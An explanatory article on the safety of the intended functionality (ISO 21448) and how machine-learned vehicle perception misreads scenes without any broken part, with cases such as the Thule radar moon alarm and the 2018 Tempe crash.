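# Harm from AI systems that work as designed but misperceive their surroundings

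## Background: hazards without a broken part

An AI system can cause harm even when every part of it works. A car's camera, computer and software may all do what their engineers specified, yet the car may brake hard for a shadow or keep driving toward a pedestrian that the software has classified as something else. This happens either because the system misperceives its surroundings or because nobody specified what it should do in that situation. Car makers use the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) for the absence of unreasonable risk from these causes, and the international standard ISO 21448 gives them a method to work toward it.

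The problem is older than machine learning. In September 1960 the US Air Force brought a radar station at Thule, Greenland, into service, the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which watched the northern approaches to the continent for Soviet missiles. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the US Air Defense Command's official account, the moon rose over the horizon on 5 October and set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. The radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, so that a climbing missile would cross both. The moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. Because no predictions of impact points followed, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers later kept echoes from the moon out of the computer.

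Nothing at Thule had broken. A pulsed radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and if the transmitter has sent more pulses by then, the computer can match the late echo to a recent pulse and place the object far too near. Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar correctly registered something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. The system's designers had not considered the moon.

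Accounts of the day differ. Wright mentions versions in which the warning carried a certainty of 99.9 per cent and caused near panic. The calmer version has better support. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, matches ADC's account that the commands treated the alarm as false. Both accounts come from inside the defence establishment, but they are also the closest to the records. Satellites and their fragments soon triggered further alarms at Thule and at the second station, in Alaska, and engineers had to install another modification in July 1961.

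### Failures, errors and ISO 26262

Twenty years later NORAD had false alarms that involved a broken part. Its computers sent other commands routine messages that normally gave the number of missiles launched as "000". In June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the Pentagon traced the malfunction to a failed 46-cent chip and to "faulty message design".

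Safety engineers have long worked against both of these causes. The chip is an example of a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular component will fail, but engineers can measure how often such components fail on average. They add duplicate parts and self-checks that detect the fault and bring the system to a safe state. The message format is an example of a systematic error, a mistake in design, code or manufacture that produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. A duplicate part does not help, because it contains the same mistake. Engineers instead address systematic errors during development by writing requirements at successive levels of detail, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and testing every level.

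For road vehicles, ISO 26262 combines these two lines of defence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems in all industries. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. An engineer applying it first asks how a malfunction could affect the vehicle, for example by locking the steering or engaging the brakes at speed. For each hazard, the engineer rates how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well a driver could still control the outcome. Together, these ratings determine how strict the countermeasures must be.

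In ISO 26262, a malfunction is a departure from the design intent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that this approach implicitly treats a system as safe if it implements its design intent perfectly. ISO's own *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) also states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The scope statement of ISO 26262, in the version that iTeh's *ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 8* reproduces, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong.

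For most of the history of car electronics, this was a reasonable assumption. An airbag should inflate only in a crash, and a few acceleration sensors supply nearly all the data needed to detect one. Engineers know from decades of testing where to set the thresholds. ISO still excludes airbags and stability control from ISO 21448 because trusted methods for designing and testing them already exist.

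### Sensing and machine learning

Automatic emergency braking is harder. The intention is easy to write down (brake if the car is about to hit a person), but no sensor measures whether something is a person. The system has to infer this from pixels and radar returns, which are always incomplete. Koopman and Widen list some of the reasons: not every radar pulse produces a return, sensors have limited range, some objects are behind others, and every measurement contains noise. Better equipment reduces these problems but cannot eliminate them. A car maker can therefore build an emergency braking system exactly to specification, with no faults, and it will still sometimes fail to brake for a person, or brake when nothing is in the way.

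Most such systems now use machine learning for the inference. The central component is usually an object detector, a program that takes a camera image or other sensor data and lists the objects in it, giving each a position, a label such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The score expresses how strongly the program's calculation favours the label. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right, and a detector can give a wrong label a high score. Engineers normally set a threshold and discard detections that score below it. With a higher threshold, a car reacts to fewer false detections but misses more real pedestrians.

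The detector learns from examples how to tell a pedestrian from a post, instead of following instructions that someone wrote, as conventional software does. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, describes the usual procedure, supervised learning. Developers collect training data, a set of examples $(x_i, u_i)$ where $x_i$ is an input, such as an image, and $u_i$ is the correct answer for it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $h_\theta$ until its outputs $h_\theta(x_i)$ are as close as possible to the answers $u_i$. The finished function goes into the car, and its behaviour depends essentially on the data.

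This weakens the second of the two traditional defences. A reviewer can check a line of code against its requirement, but "detect pedestrians" has no complete written definition, and the learned parameters mean little to a human reader. The code that runs the function may be free of bugs even when the function is wrong about an image, in which case an engineer who looks for a departure from the specification will find none.

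Training data are also only a sample of what the car will meet. Developers estimate a detector's error rate on examples held back from training, and the estimate is good for inputs of the same kind in the same proportions. On the road, the car may meet more snow, a new style of delivery vehicle, or another country's road signs. Statisticians call this change in the mix of inputs distribution shift, and it makes the measured error rate a less reliable guide to how often the detector will be wrong in use.

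Distribution shift does not explain every perception failure. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, where a learned system reacts unpredictably to new events, from a lack of robustness, where it gives inconsistent results for similar inputs. Even on an ordinary street in good weather, a detector that lacks robustness may find a pedestrian in one video frame and miss the same person in the next, though the image has hardly changed.

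### Who is driving, and where

How much a misreading matters depends on whether a person is there to correct it. In the car industry, the standard SAE J3016 defines levels of driving automation that set out the person's role. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, it does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, never needs a person to take over within its conditions. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human could.

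The term "operational design domain" is used mainly for the conditions attached to Levels 3 and 4. It means the conditions under which a system's specification says it should function, such as motorways below 60 km/h in daylight without snow. Older safety claims were also limited to a stated environment, but people usually kept the machine inside it, as when a pilot declines to fly into extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle without a driver must take over this task. It has to refuse a trip that would leave the domain, and respond with acceptable safety when a sudden change in conditions puts it outside. Both require it to detect that conditions have changed, which is another inference from sensor data that can go wrong.

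An operational design domain, which engineers write, is easy to confuse with the range of the training data, which is whatever the data happen to contain. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) distinguishes the two, giving inputs outside the domain as an example of dangers that developers know about and inputs outside the training distribution as an example of dangers they do not. A pedestrian carrying a mattress across a city street at noon may be well inside the domain but resemble nothing in the training set.

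### How ISO 21448 came about

The car industry began to address this gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. Delseny and colleagues report that the idea emerged that a piece of equipment's limitations could violate a safety goal without a failure in any of the vehicle's systems. Automotive IQ's *SOTIF* traces the new work to a sub-group within that revision. The work had produced a draft by 24 February 2017, the date of one cited by Griessnig and Schnellbach (2017) in *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262*.

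People in the industry disagreed about whether the subject needed its own standard. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, quotes Riccardo Mariani, then Intel's chief functional safety technologist, as saying "We don't think ISO 26262 is enough". Kurt Shuler, a vice-president at the chip-design company Arteris, told Yoshida that the committee's decision to separate the subject from ISO 26262 had been a "close vote" and that sceptics had questioned the need. The sceptics had a point, since ISO accepts that the limitations in question could be regarded as systematic faults. It defends the separate standard on the ground that these limitations call for different measures. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the separation creates extra work for developers, who must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent with each other.

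ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, ISO/PAS 21448, a provisional form it uses when a market needs guidance quickly. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that ISO must turn such a specification into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. The document was 54 pages long and dealt mainly with emergency systems and with Levels 1 and 2, where a driver is still watching. Developers of more automated vehicles could consult it but were warned that they might need additional measures.

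The full standard, ISO 21448:2022, followed in June 2022 and is 181 pages long. It covers Levels 1 to 5, revises the account of how hazards arise, and adds a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as when a driver stops paying attention at Level 2 or believes the system is on when it is off. ISO 26262 still covers faults, and a separate cybersecurity standard covers attacks on the vehicle's computers.

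A second edition is at an early stage. The German standards institute, DIN, gives the project's start date as 14 October 2025 in *Road vehicles*, and ISO opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. So far, the new edition's scope statement repeats that of the 2022 edition, which remains in force for now.

Manufacturers adopt ISO standards voluntarily, but regulators have taken an interest in this one from the start. The UN working party that drafts international rules for automated vehicles heard a presentation on the new specification within weeks of its publication. UNECE's *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019) records that the delegates discussed what minimum level of safety would be acceptable and how to think about the remaining risk. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires the assessors who examine a manufacturer's safety documentation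 to be competent in both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448.

The same working party was still working on the question in September 2025. According to UNECE's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025), a delegate from Tsinghua University told the group that unknown scenarios persist even after extensive testing, which makes any evaluation of an automated vehicle hard to trust. The delegate proposed a SOTIF index that would rise in steps, as vehicle emission limits have. Makers of construction equipment face a similar problem, and a committee is reviewing ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a draft that applies the approach to their machines.

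## How a functional insufficiency differs from a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes the chain of causes and effects by which a misreading leads to an injury. It illustrates part of the chain with an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for the vehicle ahead.

The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability. In the example, the software is not accurate enough to tell every road sign from a vehicle. Thousands of cars may have this weakness for years without any effect. The weakness is activated by a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario. ISO describes the condition only as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. It could be a sign on the outside of a bend, straight ahead of the car, with low sun on it. Several conditions can also build up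 gradually.

The first result is an output insufficiency, meaning that one element of the system delivers an inadequate output. In this case, it reports a vehicle where there is only a sign. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives other examples, such as missed objects, "ghost" objects and wrong predictions of where a road user will go. The hazardous behaviour is the whole car's response to that output. ISO describes it as braking "at X g for Y seconds" and leaves the numbers open. The numbers matter because half a second of gentle braking may endanger nobody, and developers can set physical limits beyond which braking counts as hazardous.

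A hazard is a potential source of harm that such behaviour causes, in this case a sudden loss of speed on a motorway. It becomes a hazardous event when it coincides with conditions in which it can lead to harm, such as a lorry following closely. Harm follows if nobody gains enough control in time, perhaps because the lorry driver has no room to stop. ISO treats the hazard as the source of harm, and the lorry and the lack of control as contributing factors. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, so a collision that only dents two cars does not count.

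Whether a weakness counts as a functional insufficiency depends on its effects. ISO calls a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A detector that confuses two species of tree has a limitation, but probably not a functional insufficiency.

### A circle in the definitions

The meaning of "hazardous behaviour" is therefore decisive. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines it. ISO's diagrams show it as the result of a triggering condition activating a functional insufficiency. But ISO defines both by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, and it defines a hazard as something hazardous behaviour causes, so the definitions are circular. Putze and colleagues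 conclude that SOTIF, the standard's central term, is not clearly defined either, because its definition depends on these terms.

They fix the definitions by starting with harm, which is already defined without the other terms. A hazard becomes a potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for people who write safety standards. Hazardous behaviour is then behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. With these two changes, the definitions of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies can keep ISO's wording.

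Putze and colleagues also found that "hazardous event" can mean either a moment or a situation that may last some time, and they propose defining it as a moment. They would also change the definition of "controllability", which ISO 26262 bases on the reactions of the people involved. A highly automated car may have nobody ready to react, so they would include the system's own response as well.

This circularity matters little when an engineer is examining one case of unwanted braking, since everyone can see what went wrong. It matters more to anyone who wants to calculate risk, as Putze and colleagues do, because they need to know exactly which events to count.

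### Specification and performance

ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. ISO's examples include a specification that omits an uncommon road sign and one that does not fully cover the distance an adaptive cruise control should keep from the car in front, so that the car follows too closely. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) adds a specified braking level that is inadequate in a given scenario. ISO also counts requirements that developers derive during development and keep in databases as part of the specification, even if their company does not call them that.

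A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range, the computer's speed or the brakes' maximum force. The emergency brake that reacts to a road sign is an example, because its developers wanted it to brake for vehicles but the software could not reliably recognise them.

A performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification can occur in the same incident. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car following a lorry that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors get only a restricted view of the lorry's load, which is a performance insufficiency. As a result, the car does not increase its distance, and this omission is the hazardous behaviour. When the ice begins to fall, the short distance leads to a hazardous event. The falling ice may also activate an insufficiency of specification, because the developers specified a poor evasive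 manoeuvre. The car then endangers a vehicle in the next lane or begins to swerve dangerously. Better sensors would help with the restricted view but would not improve the manoeuvre.

ISO also distinguishes functional insufficiencies by how many elements have to go wrong. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a condition triggers it, while a multiple-point one does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. The confusion over the road sign is single-point if the car brakes whenever its camera software reports a vehicle, and multiple-point if the car brakes only when the radar also reports an obstacle. The radar could still be wrong at the same moment, since *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) notes that radar measurements sometimes contain ghosts.

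The classification therefore depends on the architecture, and it can vary between hazards in the same car. Requiring the camera and the radar to agree before the car brakes protects against braking for no reason. However, the car will then fail to brake for a real obstacle if either sensor misses it, so each sensor's weakness is single-point for that hazard.

### Faults and insufficiencies compared

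A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a system depart from its specification, and engineers can look for it inside the vehicle. To find a functional insufficiency, they also have to look at the surroundings, because the insufficiency may have no effect until something outside the vehicle triggers it.

| | Random hardware fault | Systematic fault | Functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
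| Cause | A part wears out or breaks | A mistake in design, code or manufacture | A gap in the specification or a limit of capability, which a triggering condition activates |
| Reproducibility | The average rate is measurable, but the single case is unpredictable | The same wrong result under the same conditions | Similar in principle, but the exact scene is hard to recreate |
| How engineers find it | Self-checks and comparison with duplicate parts | Reviews and tests against requirements | Analysis of scenarios, simulation, long test drives and reports from the road |
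| What cures it | Replacing the part; a duplicate limits the effect meanwhile | Correcting the design, code or manufacturing process | A fuller specification, better or different sensors, more suitable training data, or narrower conditions of use |

A trained detector will usually give the same answer if it receives exactly the same image twice, but on the road that never happens. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that machine-learning models are highly nonlinear, so a slight variation in the input can change the output significantly. An engineer who drives back to the road sign the next day may therefore be unable to reproduce the braking. ISO adds that a complete and objective description of a scene is possible only in simulation. Sensors in a real car record the scene incompletely and with some inaccuracies, which makes it hard to know afterwards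 which detail triggered the reaction.

The difference in cause also explains why the classic remedy, a duplicate part, works for broken equipment and fails for glare. Suppose that a camera has a probability $p$ of breaking in a given hour and that the two cameras break independently. The probability that both break in that hour is

$$P(\text{both broken}) = p \times p = p^2.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the result is one in 100 million. Direct sunlight is different, because two identical cameras mounted side by side face the same sun. If the first is dazzled, the second almost certainly is too:

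$$P(\text{both dazzled}) = P(\text{first dazzled}) \times P(\text{second dazzled} \mid \text{first dazzled}) \approx P(\text{first dazzled}).$$

A second camera adds almost nothing when sunlight blinds both. A radar would help more because sunlight does not blind it, although radar has its own weaknesses. Similarly, two copies of the same trained network give the same wrong label to the same image.

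### Borderline cases and exclusions

A crashed process is a fault. If the program that runs the object detector stops, the car may miss a pedestrian just as it would if the detector had misread the image, but the remedy is to detect the crash and restart the program or stop the car. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) leaves it to functional safety standards to address such faults in the software and hardware that execute a model.

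Ice on a lens usually belongs under ISO 21448, because the camera is intact and the ice is the triggering condition. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice and a car leaving its operational design domain as examples of conditions that can lead to hazardous behaviour and call for a response. If a heater that should have melted the ice has burnt out, that is a fault under ISO 26262, and the incident needs both analyses.

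ISO 21448 also covers unfamiliar vehicle types, such as a new kind of three-wheeled delivery cart. The insufficiency is one of specification if the developers never considered such vehicles, and one of performance if they required the detector to recognise all vehicles but it could not generalise what it had learned to this one.

Researchers disagree about how to classify mislabelled training data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts defects in the training set as a type of fault specific to machine learning, alongside defects in the network's structure or the learning algorithm. Burton treats limitations in the training data as causes of insufficiencies in the trained model. Both descriptions can be right. Someone who labels a cyclist as a post has departed from the labelling instructions, and a reviewer can find and correct that mistake. In the finished car, though, nothing looks abnormal.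 The system is only slightly worse at recognising cyclists, and testers may discover this without ever tracing it to a label.

Whether ISO 21448 covers an altered road sign may depend on whether someone altered it to cause harm. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to ISO/SAE 21434, and its definition of misuse excludes using the system with intent to cause harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, takes this to exclude all antagonistic attacks and does not discuss security. But someone can put a sticker on a sign without breaking into a computer. Weather or careless graffiti could change the sign in much the same way, and ISO 21448 does cover those changes, as part of the vehicle's surroundings. Because the detector receives the same image whatever the cause, developers are better off testing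 it on defaced signs either way. Burton includes sensitivity to deliberately misleading inputs among the properties that safety requirements can address.

ISO also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. In a 2021 draft, ISO gave the example of a driver who fools the steering wheel's hand sensor with a substitute hand. Falling asleep while supervising the car, by contrast, is foreseeable misuse. ISO excludes injuries that the technology causes directly as well, such as eye damage from a lidar (laser scanner) beam, and hazards such as fire and electric shock unless the intended functionality causes them.

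Airbags are usually excluded, but according to the draft, SOTIF work could become relevant to them if a manufacturer replaced the usual acceleration sensors with complex sensing of the road and the cabin. A function comes into scope when it depends on interpreting a situation.

### Are insufficiencies just systematic faults?

Like a systematic fault, a functional insufficiency arises during development and is present in every copy of the product, and adding a duplicate does not remove it. ISO accepts the comparison but distinguishes the two because insufficiencies call for different measures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe.

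The conceptual reply works well for insufficiencies of specification. If a specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, comparing the product with the specification will not reveal the problem, so someone has to question the specification.

The distinction between a fault and a functional insufficiency works less well for performance. If a detector is required to recognise every pedestrian within 50 metres, missing one at 40 metres deviates from the requirement, and an engineer could reasonably call this a systematic fault. If the requirement is reworded to call for recognition in 99.9 per cent of cases, the same miss may be within the specification. ISO's definition of intended behaviour has a similar effect. It allows for the inherent limits of the components, so a camera dazzled by the sun may be behaving as its developers intended.

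The practical reply is therefore the stronger one. A code reviewer who finds a division by zero can correct it and show that it is gone, but nobody can do that for a detector's occasional failure to recognise a pedestrian. Engineers have to find out when the failure happens, make it rarer and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety. The two standards thus cover different causes of harm but share the same measure of success.

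General engineering vocabulary does not settle the question either. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meanings across standards. It adopts definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error is a wrong state or a human mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. Burton uses an older model by Avizienis and colleagues that reverses this order. In that model, a fault produces an erroneous state, which then leads to a failure.

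### Components without a complete specification

Machine learning raises a more basic objection, since it is unclear what "as designed" means for a learned component. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 assumes complete safety requirements for each component. A pedestrian detector cannot have them, because people understand categories like "pedestrian" partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. The training set cannot replace the missing requirements, because it gives answers only for the examples in it, while a specification covers every case that fits its terms, potentially an infinite number.

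Burton's solution is to specify constraints on the component's behaviour instead of the correct answer for every input. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Developers need to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far behind another object the system must still detect one, and how many wrong classifications in a row are tolerable before the car does something unsafe. Burton writes the result as a contract:

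$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs, and $M(i)$ is the machine-learning system's output for input $i$. $A$ stands for assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, and $G$ for guarantees about the output. In words, whenever the assumptions hold, the output must fulfil the guarantees.

Nobody can prove this for every possible image of a street. Burton therefore uses a weaker condition, which requires a sufficiently high probability that the guarantees hold:

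$$P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \geq AC.$$

$AC$, the acceptance criterion, is in this case the lowest acceptable probability of a correct output. A developer who sets it below 1 has accepted some wrong outputs in advance. Whether the component works as designed then depends on how often it is right overall, so a single missed pedestrian does not show whether it meets its specification. Developers also cannot know the true probability exactly, because they do not know how often each kind of input will occur on the road.

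Putze and colleagues identify a related ambiguity in the standard as a whole. ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, but what society demands, what the engineers intended and what they wrote down can all differ. A specification may accurately record the wrong aim, which is a different problem from misperceiving the road.

Only some of these difficulties are specific to machine learning. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from operating in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. The designers of the radar at Thule, for example, overlooked the moon, although the radar used no machine learning. Nolte and colleagues regard other problems as specific to learned systems, including the quality of class labels and whether a dataset covers enough of the possible inputs.

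### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI errors

In December 2024 ISO published a separate specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues find this useful because it includes machine learning but excludes programs that only follow predefined rules. Some broader legal and technical definitions of AI would cover those programs too.

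ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies. Developers adapt ISO 26262 to address an AI system's malfunctions and extend ISO 21448 to address its functional insufficiencies. The specification covers random hardware errors and systematic errors as well as output insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance but does not interpret the surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, describes the first step as deciding where ISO 26262 applies unchanged and where developers need to adapt it.

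The main conceptual addition is a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from. In Burton's earlier model, the chain starts with a cause such as unsuitable training data or a change in the operating environment. This leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, which leads to a wrong output on certain inputs. A later processing step, such as a plausibility check, may still catch the error. If it does not, the system may act unsafely. Developers can intervene by improving the data, retraining the model or adding checks on its outputs.

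Whether mislabelled data counts as a fault or as a cause of insufficiencies matters less under ISO/PAS 8800, because its life cycle for datasets includes safety analysis and verification, which give developers a reason to look for bad labels in either case. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification also recommends using insufficiencies found in operation to derive safety requirements.

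*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues likewise find that the specification requires a traceable connection between the vehicle's safety and the AI component's but gives no specific method for establishing one. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

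ISO plans to replace its 2024 specification with a series. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which is to set out the definitions and concepts for the rest. The 2024 scope statement lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. The new scope statement refers only to "AI errors", and ISO has not yet published the definitions, so it is unclear whether faults and insufficiencies will remain separate categories.

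## How machine-learned perception misreads a scene

Most automated cars drive from interpreted sensor data rather than directly from raw images. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), cameras, radars and lidars record raw data, and perception software, much of it machine-learned, interprets and combines it. The result is typically a list like an object detector's, but with each road user's speed added. The planning software uses this list to work out a path.

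Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors of existence, classification and state in the list of objects that a perception system produces. The list may omit a real object or include one that isn't there, label a pedestrian as a cyclist, or give a speed that is too low. These errors can begin at almost any stage between the lens and the finished list, so an engineer who finds a pedestrian missing still has to work out whether the cause was a sensor, the detector or the software that combines their outputs.

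### Light, lasers and range

A camera pixel can register only so much light. Beyond that limit it records its maximum value, and detail near the light source disappears. *DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used dash-cam footage from China that shows this danger. A car was driving at night on a road wet with rain, which reflected the headlights of an oncoming vehicle. An electric bicycle crossed the median and collided with the car. Where glare pushes pixels to their limit, better software cannot recover a bicycle, because the image no longer contains it.

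Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, which it sends out at fixed angles. The pulses spread apart as they travel, so fewer of them hit a distant object. For a person of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $r$, the number of returns is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta\varphi},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\varphi$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. If the steps are 0.2 degrees across and 0.4 degrees up and down, a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 56 pulses at 25 metres but only three or four at 100 metres. Three or four points are very little from which to tell a pedestrian from a post. Bad weather removes some of them: Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, explain that fog, rain and snow scatter the light, which makes lidar returns sparse and unstable. Radar copes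 better with weather but gives only a coarse outline.

Sensors also differ in how far they reach. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar reached up to 180 metres and its lidar just over 100. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. Based on the speeds and distances in the agency's report, the car was about 108 metres from her at the first detection and 100 metres at the second. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 40 metres away. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

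### Labels, cues and confidence

Even a clear image can mislead a detector if it differs too much from the training data. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning in words and produces a path for the car without the usual intermediate list of objects. Alpamayo's developers had trained it on real footage, but Nguyen and colleagues ran it in the CARLA simulator. On an empty suburban road, its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that called for acceleration, the car finished every time, which showed that the false description had contributed to the car getting stuck.

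Another kind of error arises when the right answer is not among the available labels. A detector might offer a choice of car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, for example, when the object ahead is a deer. The usual way of calculating confidence can hide the problem. Many classifiers compute a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and convert it with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

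The classifier converts its raw scores into confidences that always add up to 1. Suppose it has only three labels and gives a deer a raw score of 5 for "cyclist", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "vehicle". It then reports a cyclist with about 98 per cent confidence. This only means that the deer resembles a cyclist much more than it resembles a pedestrian or a vehicle.

Developers can add a label for everything else, but they must then decide what the car should assume about objects with that label. The Tempe system had the labels "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" and "other", and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. One and a half seconds before the impact, it labelled the woman "other" when she was already partly in the car's lane, and it planned to pass to the right of her, the side she was walking toward. The NTSB found that the system never labelled her as a pedestrian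 because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, this omission was an insufficiency of specification.

A high score can also be wrong when the label exists. The simulated driving tests in *Fail2Drive* (2026) include an advertisement or bus stop with a picture of a walking child, which a car should not react to. The picture has the outline and colours of a child, so a detector that has learned these features may well score it highly. Depth and setting distinguish the picture from a real child, but a detector that works on one image at a time has little information about depth.

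Training also rewards a model for using any regularity that leads to the right answer, whether or not the developers intended it. In the version of CARLA that *Fail2Drive* uses, the training scenarios contain pedestrians only where they matter to the driving task. A model may therefore learn to react strongly whenever people are present, and one of the tests checks for this by placing a crowd on the pavement.

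Real footage can contain similar regularities. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stationary car into the test vehicle's path in real driving scenes. In its written reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases, and its successor, Alpamayo 2, did so in 24 per cent. The researchers suspect a bias from training data in which the car ahead is usually moving, but they did not test this directly.

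### Combining sensors and following objects

When several sensors detect something, the software must determine which readings belong to the same object and which to prioritize. At Tempe it gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent detections. The radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed. Less than half a second later the lidar detected her too, but the system treated this as a new object with no history. It therefore temporarily had no estimate of her speed, and it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

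The software also has to recognise that an object in one scan is the same as an object in the previous one. It estimates velocity from the change in position,

$$v = \frac{x(t_2) - x(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1},$$

so it needs two positions that it attributes to the same object. The Tempe system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. The NTSB's reconstruction shows how often this happened.

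| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
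| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
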